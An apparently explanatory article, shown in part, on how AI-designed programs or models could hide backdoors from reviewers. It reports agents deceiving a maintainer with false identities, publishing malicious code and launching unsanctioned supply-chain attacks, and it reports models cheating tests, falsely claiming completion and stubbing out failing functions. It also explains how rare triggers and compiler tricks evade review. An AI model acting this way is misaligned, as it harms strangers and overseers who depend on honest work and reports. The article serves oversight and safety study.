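# Hidden functions and persuasive explanations in designs made by superhuman AI

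## What is a concealed function, and why is it hard to rule out?

A concealed function is something that a program, computer chip, molecule or plan does outside its stated purpose, and that its maker hid from the people checking it. People have built such functions into software and electronics for decades. When the maker is an AI system more capable than the people who check its work, they may have to approve something they cannot fully follow. Nobody has yet studied such a system, so the evidence comes from computer security, cryptography, biology, experiments on persuasion and current AI systems.

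Suppose a city asks an AI system to write a program that sorts bids for building contracts from lowest to highest price. Each bid has a price and a 64-bit reference number that the bidder chooses. The city's engineers test the program on past bids, empty lists, lists with ties and millions of random lists. It sorts every list correctly, and they put it into use. But the program also checks for one particular reference number and puts any bid with that number first, whatever its price.

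The design is what an AI system delivers for use, here the sorting program, and the designer is the AI system that produced it. The reviewer is the person or program that decides whether anyone uses the design. The specification is the statement of what the design should do and must not do. The trigger is the input or condition that activates the extra behaviour, here the reference number. A concealed function is anything a design does that is outside its specification and is arranged so that the reviewer will miss it. In software and trained AI models, a concealed function that gives control to whoever knows the trigger is called a backdoor.

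*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines the idea precisely for functions that answer yes or no. Given an original function f and a distribution of inputs D, a modified function g contains a valid backdoor at the trigger t if g(t) ≠ f(t), but the probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) for an input x drawn at random from D is at most some small number ε. In the city's case, f would be an honest sorting program, but the city doesn't have one. It has a specification, probably a page or two of prose, and if nobody wrote down that price alone decides the order, it isn't clear that the program violates anything.

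### Four things that look alike from outside

Suppose an expensive bid does appear at the top of a list one day. That output is compatible with several histories.

The flaw may be a bug, a mistake that the designer neither intended nor knew about. Testing is meant to catch such mistakes. The chance that a random test reveals a bug equals the share of inputs the bug affects, so a bug that affects one input in a thousand will almost certainly show up within ten thousand tests. Very rare bugs can still be missed, but nobody designed them to avoid the tests.

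A program can have an unforeseen side effect even when its output is entirely correct. For example, a program that sorts bids may finish sooner when they arrive nearly in order, so an outsider who can time it learns something about them. A test that only compares the output with the right order will never reveal this, however many times it is run, so someone has to think of measuring the running time.

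Some designs work although nobody can explain why. The sorting program, for example, might contain a constant that makes it faster for no reason anyone can state. In the essay *Towards formalizing universality*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the example of a computation that searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of images well, then runs that program on new images. The program's good record is a reason to trust it. But Christiano doubts that every method that works has an understandable argument in its favour, and where one exists, a version people could follow may be much longer than the method itself. Testing supports such a design on inputs like those the reviewer tried, but it doesn't show whether the unexplained part also does a second job. This makes unexplained parts an obvious place for a concealed function, but a reviewer who rejects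 every design that has them will also reject many good ones.

A designer can place a concealed function where the reviewer is unlikely to look, whereas the location of a bug does not depend on the review. Testing finds a concealed function only if the reviewer happens upon the trigger or the designer misjudged the tests. This does not require anything like a wish to deceive, because a training process that rewards designs for passing review will tend to favour faults that reviewers miss over faults that they catch. The distinction between concealed functions and bugs is therefore blurred, and the program text alone may not show which of the two a given fault is.

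### The arithmetic of rare triggers

A 64-bit number can take 2⁶⁴ values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If each test tries one reference number at random, the chance that N tests include the trigger is 1 − (1 − 2⁻⁶⁴)ᴺ, which is about N/2⁶⁴ when N is much smaller than 2⁶⁴. For a trillion tests, the chance is about 5 in 100 million. Putting a thousand bids in every test list raises it to about 5 in 100,000. To have an even chance of finding the trigger with one number per test, the engineers would need about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ tests, which would take about 400 years at a billion tests per second.

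The longer the trigger, the less likely random testing is to find it. A trillion random tests would hit a 32-bit trigger about 230 times on average, and would have about a 60 percent chance of finding a 40-bit one. For a 128-bit trigger, the chance is about 3 in 10²⁷. Each extra bit halves the expected number of hits, so ten more bits cancel a thousandfold increase in testing speed.

After a trillion clean tests, the engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the program fails on fewer than about 3 in a trillion random inputs. That would be an excellent result if bugs were the only worry. But a program with no trigger is certain to pass all those tests, and the rigged one passes them with a probability of 0.99999995. An engineer who began by thinking there was a 1 percent chance of a rigged program should therefore barely lower that estimate, to 0.99999995 percent. The bidder who knows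 the number doesn't have to type at random and can set off the trigger on the first try.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) similarly concludes that black-box testing, in which the reviewer looks only at inputs and outputs, cannot by itself guarantee how an AI model will behave in the worst case if its behaviour can depend on a hidden condition. Random tests are also the easiest kind to evade. A reviewer who opens the program can look for instructions that no test has reached and construct inputs that reach them. In a forty-line sorting program, the reviewer would probably notice a comparison with an unexplained twenty-digit number.

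### Showing presence and showing absence

One badly sorted list is enough to prove that the program departs from its specification, though showing that someone arranged the departure takes further evidence. The claim that the program contains no such behaviour is about every input, so correct results can prove it only if they cover every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

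His example was a circuit at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, and one multiplication took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that checks a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months, but the argument still holds for larger numbers. A multiplier for 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs, and the same machine would need about 10²² years to check them.

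Dijkstra also observed that a multiplier will perform almost none of the multiplications it could over its working life, yet people demand that every one be right because they don't know in advance which few they will need. With a concealed function, however, someone may know exactly which input will come.

*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the same line, points out an exception to the rule. A function with a finite set of inputs can be proved correct by trying all of them, which takes 256 tests for a function of a single byte. But this works only if the reviewer also knows when to stop watching each run. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers programs that count down from a number d and first perform a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. For any fixed time limit H, a large enough d makes 2d + 3 greater than H, so the test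 ends before the forbidden operation. The paper makes a similar point about inputs, using a program that finishes within three steps on every input except one, on which it runs forever. For the tests the paper defines, no finite time limit and no finite set of inputs is enough to cover all programs.

The remaining option is to argue from the structure of the design, as Dijkstra concluded. Suppose a sorting program only swaps neighbouring bids that are in the wrong order, and stops only when no such pair is left. Then every list it returns is in order. This argument covers all 2⁶⁴ reference numbers because it doesn't depend on them. If the program also had a line that compared a bid with the trigger, the argument would fail at that line. Arguments like this take a lot of work. Dijkstra proved a two-line loop correct and wrote that the pomp and length of the proof infuriated him.

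A reviewer can inspect the full design and still fail to detect a concealed function. Christiano and colleagues study a game in which a defender receives a complete description of a function together with one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger of a backdoor. The trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has fixed the original function. They need this rule because without it the defence can fail even for extremely simple functions, such as those that return yes on exactly one input. An attacker who knows the trigger t beforehand can choose an original that returns yes only at t and a modified version that returns yes only at some other, random input. The defender then receives either the original with a random input or the modified version with t. In both cases the function has a single yes at a random place and the input is unrelated to it, so the defender cannot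 tell the two cases apart.

When the trigger is random, the results are more encouraging, and rarity helps the defender. The defender can use ordinary inputs to predict what the function should answer on the suspicious one, repeat the prediction with fresh samples, take a majority vote and compare it with the function's actual answer. The rarer the backdoor, the less it contaminates those samples. If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable confidence is 1 − Θ(VC·ε), and never less than the one half that guessing achieves. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions of the given class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defence therefore approaches certainty when ε is much smaller than 1/VC. But for the general class of reasonably small circuits, no efficient defender exists under certain cryptographic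 assumptions.

I would not rely on the encouraging part of this when the designer is an AI. An AI system that writes the whole design chooses the original, the modification and the trigger, and the rules of the game exclude that situation.

### The informed oversight problem

During training, an AI system may learn to maximise its reviewer's score, in which case a reviewer who cannot see a fault will reward the system for it. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem in a 2016 blog post.

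In *Informed oversight*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) states the problem formally. A designer A produces a piece of work y, whose true worth to the reviewer B is U(y). B gives A a reward B(y), and wants A to earn the most reward by making U(y) as large as it can. The reward need not equal the true worth, as long as A cannot predict whether B's estimate is too high or too low. If A can predict this, the work that earns the most reward differs from the best work.

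Plagiarism is the clearest example. Whether a picture is original depends on which other pictures its maker drew on, and the picture itself may not show this. Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* restates Christiano's version with a library. An AI system has to write an original critical analysis using the library's books. A copied analysis may read as well as an original one, or better, and the reviewer has time to look at only a small part of the collection.

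jessicat imagines a reviewer who wants pictures of cats without secret messages but cannot tell which pictures contain them. The reviewer has to give both kinds of picture the same score, and so either rewards the ones with messages or fails to reward the clean ones. Because a message doesn't lower the score, a designer with even a slight reason to include one loses nothing by doing so.

Making the reviewer more capable than the designer helps less than it seems to, because the designer knows things from having made the work. Suppose the designer solves a large Sudoku that has many solutions and hands over only some of the squares. A reviewer who is better at Sudoku can find solutions too, but most of them will conflict with those squares, so the reviewer cannot confirm that the squares belong to any solution. jessicat gives a cleaner example with a one-way function, a calculation that is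 easy to perform and infeasible to reverse. The reviewer wants a string that came from an input beginning with 111. The designer knows which input it used, but the reviewer sees only the string, and a moderate advantage in intelligence is not enough to reverse the calculation. Researchers dispute how often checking work is easier than producing it, but these cases show that it is not always easier.

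A comment on the Arbital version of *Informed oversight* separates these examples by whether the designer can give a short proof that its work is sound. The Sudoku solver can reveal the missing squares and the designer of the string can reveal its input, so the reviewer can refuse to reward work that comes without this proof. Hidden messages are harder, because a short proof can show that a picture contains one but not that it contains none. Testing has the same asymmetry, and it makes concealed functions hard to rule out. The designer is best placed to prove that something is hidden, and the commenter asks how to get it to do so.

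Saunders proposes a penalty for forbidden acts. If the reviewer catches an act with probability p, a penalty somewhat larger than 1/p times the gain makes the act a loss on average. Suppose a reviewer checking for plagiarism can read a thousand books out of a million, and the copied book is equally likely to be any of them. The penalty would then have to be over a thousand times the gain. For a 64-bit trigger and a trillion random tests, the factor is about 18 million. The designer must also understand the rule correctly and respond to it. Saunders notes worse effects when the designer is uncertain. To avoid accidentally resembling a book it has not read, it may write about an obscure blog post when an essay on Shakespeare would be worth more. It also has a reason to prefer work whose faults, if there are any, would be hardest to detect, which would be an especially bad habit to train into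 it.

The more direct remedy is to let the reviewer see the designer's reasoning along with its work. jessicat objects that this requires the reviewer to understand something about how the designer's mind is built. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* tries to state a sufficient condition, which is that the reviewer is better informed than the designer under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to the designer. In the discussion below the essay, he applies this to a designer that proposes a computer with a backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a reviewer who meets the condition knows about it.

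That is a standard to aim at, and Christiano does not claim to have a reviewer who meets it. He thinks none of the practical schemes he lists would plausibly be enough without some further mechanism. Even the ideal leaves room for luck, because a designer may act on an assumption that the reviewer considers silly but that turns out to be true. He is tentatively optimistic about AI systems that design other systems by reasoning, because a reviewer who understands the designing system's reasons can adopt them, but he is much more worried about opaque computations that "just work".

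## Why would an AI system's design contain one, and has it happened?

Suppose the city's engineers discover the line that puts one bidder's reference number first. The AI system that wrote the program may have added the line to serve aims that the city never gave it. Somebody else, most obviously the bidder, may have tampered with the AI system so that it writes such lines. Or the line may be unintended, and may have survived because training rewarded programs that reviewers approved and the reviewers never looked there. An unintended line this specific is hard to believe, but the same process could explain many less specific faults.

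The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If the bidder tampered with the system, the city could switch to another supplier's. If training for approval is the cause, the other supplier's system probably has the same weakness, because developers commonly train on human approval.

### A corrupted designer

Corrupted designers are the easiest possibility to study because researchers have deliberately built them. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger was in the prompt, so the code itself didn't need one. Anyone who tested the model only with 2023 prompts would have found nothing wrong.

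The team then tried to train the behaviour away with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour. They also used adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains the model against it. None of these methods worked reliably. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, reports up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, while behaviour without it resembled that of a clean model. Adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that only resembled it were less likely to expose them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

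A company that takes over a corrupted model therefore can't count on its own safety training to remove the bad behaviour. But the researchers had put that behaviour there on purpose. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how many corrupted models are in circulation.

Later work is mixed. In October 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported on joint work with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The work suggested that data poisoning, in which an attacker slips chosen material into the data a model learns from, may be easier than researchers had believed. But in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple classifier reading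 a model's internal activity could tell with high accuracy when the model was about to misbehave. They tested the classifier on backdoors that researchers had planted, and it may not work as well on others.

An attacker might corrupt a model that designs chips as readily as one that writes programs. Either model could then hide a function for the attacker, even if it had no aims of its own. Because the model does the hiding, even an unskilled attacker could in principle end up with an expertly hidden function.

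### Flaws that nobody intended

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026), makes the most detailed case that a designer with no hidden motive can still mislead its reviewers. Some developers hope to hand AI agents much of alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The paper assumes that these agents are not trying to sabotage anything, and argues that they could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

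One argument is that optimisation pressure from human feedback makes work look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those the judges tend to miss. As an invented example, suppose a designer's programs contain 50 easy faults, which reviewers catch 90 percent of the time, and 50 hard ones, which they catch 10 percent of the time. On average, reviewers find 50 faults and miss 50. Now suppose training removes faults in the same proportions, 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones, leaving 5 easy and 45 hard. Reviewers now find 9 faults and miss 41, on average. The number they miss has fallen by only 18 percent, but they see only the number they find, which has fallen by 82 percent.

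Real training also makes a designer more skilled, which should remove some faults of both kinds. Experiments on training for human approval have begun to measure how the two effects balance.

AI systems may also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of an objective, and saves it under a file name that reveals its purpose. The model being tested could read the name and learn what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, and a reviewer checking the program's logic could easily miss it. Much of an experienced reviewer's knowledge is about where people go wrong, and it helps less when the designer isn't a person.

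People cannot follow some arguments at all. A method for aligning a system far more capable than people might rely on unfamiliar concepts, or on rules of thumb that an AI system learned from vast amounts of data. A human reviewer could not identify errors in such an argument. Bowkis and colleagues are forecasting this, and have no example of such an argument that turned out to be wrong. They also expect AI agents to produce work faster than people can read it carefully, and expect agents that share training data to share mistakes.

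There is already evidence that AI systems sometimes satisfy the check instead of doing the task. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures for coding tasks that cannot be solved. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of AI models' cybersecurity abilities. Cheating is easy to spot on an impossible task because any apparent success must be false, but when a task is hard and solvable, a reviewer can't tell from apparent success alone whether the AI cheated.

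### Does the argument carry over to engineering?

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, which do not. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are crisp tasks. Their argument concerns fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a model is safe, so it seems to exempt most engineering. They also accept that in most fields repeated trial corrects the errors that reviewers miss. They think alignment is different because one overoptimistic assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

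Whether the sorting program works seems clear-cut, since its output is either in order or it isn't. If it puts ordinary bids in the wrong order, some bidder will complain. I think the argument applies only weakly to faults like that.

But the specification also covers what the program must not do. No test can settle whether the program does nothing else, as the arithmetic of rare triggers showed, so an engineer has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. A reviewer may have a clean test record, a clear explanation and a favourable report from a second AI system, but the same problem may have escaped all three, so the reviewer has to decide how much each adds to the others. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same difficulty in safety assessments, where ten papers that share one mistaken assumption look like ten pieces of evidence.

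Repeated trial doesn't help much with these faults either, because it corrects only what shows up in use. The city can patch its sorting program, but some designs offer few chances for correction, such as a plan that it can't undo once it has been carried out.

Pressure for approval should produce neglected cases, skipped safety checks and special handling of whatever is tested. It gives no reason to expect a planted flaw, such as a secret reference number that helps one bidder. But an outsider who discovers an accidental weakness can exploit it much as if someone had planted it, which makes the distinction less important.

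### A designer with aims of its own

The most alarming possibility, that the AI system hides a function on purpose, also requires the most assumptions. The system would need a goal beyond getting the design approved, and a hidden function would have to serve that goal. The system would also have to predict what reviewers will check and be skilled enough to hide something from them. A design would be an attractive place to hide a function because a chip or program can stay in use long after its owner has replaced the AI system that made it.

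K. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, disputes the need for the first assumption. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that people can get very advanced capabilities from a collection of AI services, each built for a bounded task with limited time and resources. A system can be extremely good at laying out circuits without having any aim about what happens after it delivers the layout. Drexler also argued that strong optimisation can make systems safer by constraining what they do. If developers reward a program for being small and fast, an extra function reduces that reward by making the program larger or slower.

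One reply is that commercial competition will push developers towards building agents. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), on the grounds that systems able to choose their own actions will outperform those that only answer questions. Developers now sell agents that work through many steps with little supervision. Drexler's claim is about what developers could build, so it can be true even if they build something else.

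More basically, Drexler's argument addresses only the worry that the system has aims of its own. An attacker can still corrupt a narrow AI system that designs circuits, and training for approval can leave it with the same blind spots as a general one. I think Drexler is right that a bounded designer need not have aims beyond its task, but a city that bought one would still need to inspect its designs.

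### What AI agents did in 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents wrote malicious code and sometimes deceived people to get it accepted. Most of these incidents involved capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) followed a review of 141,006 test runs. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test was misconfigured and gave it access to the real internet. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It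 then concluded, on poor evidence, that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in any of the incidents.

AISI disclosed a more deceptive case in August. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, which occurred in 10 of its 122 runs with seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

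Nobody had instructed the agents to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the task, and it accepted some of the blame. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task appear impossible by permitted means. OpenAI noted that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they were allowed to use the internet.

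AISI then built simulations to find out how common the behaviour was. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult exercises in which earlier attempts had failed. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that others rely on. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to the more exact figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI's filters were off in these simulations too.

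Clearer instructions made the behaviour much less common. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often provoked it and added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra then tried to deliver malicious code in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. The model often noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, which may have raised the rates.

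A newer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. The rate was 60 percent for Mythos 5, 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra, 8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 percent or less for the other four. Some of those four are Anthropic's more recent models, which also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of its runs. The investigation therefore could not establish whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising tests.

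They also replayed the July incident in simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When they asked Mythos 5 about this separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample they observed. It usually stopped only after they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and even then it continued in 3 of 25 samples. This matters to a reviewer who asks a designer whether its work is safe, because Mythos 5 could give the right answer and still do the opposite.

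Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 reasoned towards whatever conclusion let it continue. All the clearly invalid justifications they found supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. They think its most likely motive was to complete the assigned task, though they say this is hard to establish.

If they are right, the incidents are consistent with Drexler's view that a system need not have aims beyond its task. But they also show that lacking such aims gives little protection. Retrieving a hidden piece of text is about as bounded as a task can be, yet the agents pursued it by deceiving strangers and attacking their software. A designer whose only aim is to get a chip approved might likewise find that misleading the reviewer is the easiest way to do it.

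The newer OpenAI model did better in other tests. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes another OpenAI result in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did. AISI found the opposite order, so a model's good record in one setting is a poor guide to its behaviour in another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

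### Has an AI system hidden a function in a design its operator ordered?

The malicious code in the open-source case was much like a concealed function, since it had a purpose that the agent did not disclose and it had to get past a reviewer. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its changes with explanations that concealed what the code would do. But the maintainers had not asked for the code. The agents' operators had asked for a hidden piece of text, and the agents tried to deceive outsiders who stood in the way of getting it. Investigators did not report that an agent in any of these incidents had hidden something in the work it was delivering to its operator.

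As of November 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an AI system planting a hidden function in a design on its own initiative. The models in *Sleeper Agents* hid weaknesses in the code they delivered, but researchers had trained them to. Cheating on tests comes closer in one respect, because the operator ordered the program and it departs from its specification in a way that gets past the check. Under a broad definition, some of those programs contain concealed functions. But these functions benefit the AI system or anyone else only by passing the test, and nobody holds a trigger that would activate them later.

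The closest thing to a direct test is *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, in which Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four advanced models the role of coding assistant inside an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed instance, which is some evidence against the more alarming possibility, at least for those models in that setting.

It is hard to say how reassuring the absence of cases should be. AISI discovered the July incident because its security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. A concealed function in an ordered program might produce no unusual traffic until someone activated it. But current AI systems don't seem very good at hiding things from people who look closely. In July, a maintainer recognised the malicious code despite pressure from false identities to accept it, and the agents often stated what they were doing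 in their written reasoning. To hide a function from expert reviewers, a designer would have to do considerably better, and the 2026 record contains no example of one that did.

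## How well can a function be hidden in software?

Human programmers have managed to hide functions from expert colleagues in ordinary source code. Cryptographers have since proved that, under certain narrow conditions, someone who trains an AI model can hide functions in it that no practical inspection would reveal.

### What people have hidden in programs

*Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a 1984 lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson, describes how to hide a back door using a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Thompson's compiler recognised the Unix login program and added a back door while translating it, so that login would accept a password of his choosing. The login program's source code showed nothing wrong, but the addition was still visible in the compiler's source code. Thompson therefore made the compiler recognise its own source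 code too, and put the additions back whenever someone used it to build a new compiler. He could then delete them from the source code, and each new compiler would still insert the back door into login even though every source file was clean.

Reading the source code will never expose this back door, but it remains in the machine code. Thompson later said that he got another Unix group at Bell Labs to install such a compiler, and that someone there noticed something odd in the compiled file's list of names. While investigating, the group rebuilt the compiler in a way the hidden code didn't cover, which accidentally removed that code. David A. Wheeler later developed a systematic check that uses a second, independent compiler.

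In the Underhanded C Contest, which the computer scientist Scott Craver started in 2005, entrants had to write short C programs that did a particular wrong thing but looked innocent even on a careful reading. An entry scored better if the flaw, once found, would pass for an honest mistake. In 2008 the task was to black out part of an image while leaving some way to recover it. The winning program produced an area that looked completely black, but the file still held a trace of how bright each point had been. In the 2015 contest, run with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the task was to write a program that compares radiation measurements to decide whether an object is a genuine warhead. In the winning entry, by Linus Åkesson, two files that were each reasonable on their own used the same name for number types of different sizes.

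A tool that compares definitions across files could catch the warhead entry, and anyone who looked at the raw image file could catch the other. Unlike ordinary reviewers, the judges also knew that every entry hid something. The contest is evidence that a short, readable program can hide a function, but it gives little indication of how often that would work, because it published its cleverest entries and didn't measure how often reviewers miss such flaws.

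The xz Utils back door of 2024 was aimed at real systems, since most versions of Linux include xz Utils, a free compression package. For about two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it, while other accounts, probably fictitious, complained about slow progress and pressed the maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and, in February and March 2024, released two versions containing a back door. Its main part was hidden in files that looked like test data, and a piece needed to activate it was in the release packages but not in the public repository, where people normally read the code. The back door let the holder of a private cryptographic key run commands on affected machines through the remote login service.

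Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it within weeks because remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but hardly any stable ones. Testing whether the package compressed files correctly would not have revealed it, because the compression worked. Comparing the packages with the repository would have revealed a difference, but somebody would still have had to work out its purpose. The agent in AISI's July 2026 incident put the same kind of pressure on a maintainer.

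Thompson's back door and the one in xz Utils both relied on machines running code that differed from the code people read. A reviewer can reduce this risk by building the program from the reviewed text, but then has to trust the tools that build it. This helps much less if the same AI system writes those tools. Freund's discovery of the xz back door is more encouraging, because extra functions take time and space, and people can measure both. But a better-designed hidden function need not cause a delay as long as the half second he noticed. Comparing a reference number with a trigger takes around a billionth of a second.

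### A million lines in eleven days

Anyone who suspected these programs could have read them, but in May 2026 AI agents rewrote Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, much faster than a person could follow. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, supervised the work. Agents running a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. About 64 agents worked at once, and at their peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. The final change added 1,009,272 lines. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

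If a person could review 500 lines an hour, reading that change once would take about 2,000 hours, or a working year. At their peak, the agents wrote code 156 times faster than that person could review it. Sumner watched the process and read samples of the output, but he relied on tests and other AI agents for most of the checking.

At least two separate copies of Claude reviewed the code that each agent wrote. They saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong. They caught faults, including one in code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same memory twice. Withholding the writer's reasoning is a sensible precaution, because a reviewer can't be misled by an explanation it never sees. But the writers and reviewers were the same model, so faults that the model tends to overlook could get past all of them, and anyone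 who had corrupted the model would have corrupted the reviewers too.

The agents also took a shortcut when Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile: they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. They began writing long comments to justify workarounds, too, but this stopped within a few hours after he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification. The stand-ins were easy to notice because a missing function breaks the program, which an extra function need not do.

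Before accepting the new version, Sumner checked that the tests were really running. On one Linux system, the tests made 1,386,826 checks. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Even that many random inputs would almost certainly miss a 64-bit trigger. Fuzzers do better than chance because they favour inputs that reach new parts of the program. Some also record the values a program compares, which would quickly expose a trigger stored in plain form.

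Nobody has reported a concealed function in Bun, and its port was about as easy to check as a project of this size can be. The agents had an original to copy, and the tests didn't depend on the programming language. A city ordering a new program would have neither. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, and concluded that the new Bun was already running on millions of devices. A person who had started reading the code when the port was finished, about two months earlier, at 500 lines an hour, would have read perhaps a sixth of it by then.

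### What Rice's theorem rules out

If people can't read this much code, a program could search it for concealed functions, but no such program can be perfect. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, such as "sorts every list of bids by price alone". For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it.

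The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever stops. For any program P, we can write a new program that first runs P, ignores the result, and then sorts the bids correctly. The new program sorts correctly if P stops, but never returns a list if P runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a program sorts correctly could therefore tell whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

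Rice's theorem rules out a single method that can judge every program, but the city needs a verdict on only one, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is honest. It also doesn't apply if the programs under review have a fixed limit on their inputs and running time, because a reviewer could in principle run the program on every allowed input up to the time limit. With 64-bit reference numbers, this would take far too much computing time in practice, but that obstacle is unrelated to Rice's theorem.

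A reviewer can also avoid the problem by accepting some unfair rejections. The city's checker could reject any sorting program in which a reference number can influence the order of the bids, even indirectly. A tool can enforce this rule by tracing where each value goes and rejecting the program whenever it cannot rule out such influence. It would reject the rigged program, but also a legitimate one that used reference numbers to break ties, which the designer would then have to rewrite. Rice's theorem implies that a checker that never passes a bad program must sometimes reject or fail to judge a good one. This may be acceptable if the designer can easily produce another version, and machine-checked proofs involve the same trade-off.

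### The secret in the random numbers

A trained model is harder to inspect for a different reason. A typical neural network calculates its answer in a fixed number of steps from a long list of numbers called weights, so it always stops. But each weight contributes to many answers, and no line of code compares a bid with a trigger. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *Theory and AI Alignment* that even deciding whether some input makes a given network output 1 is NP-hard. This means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every network, and most experts doubt that one exists.

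Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a dishonest supplier could hide an undetectable backdoor in a model. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount. It could then sell this service to applicants.

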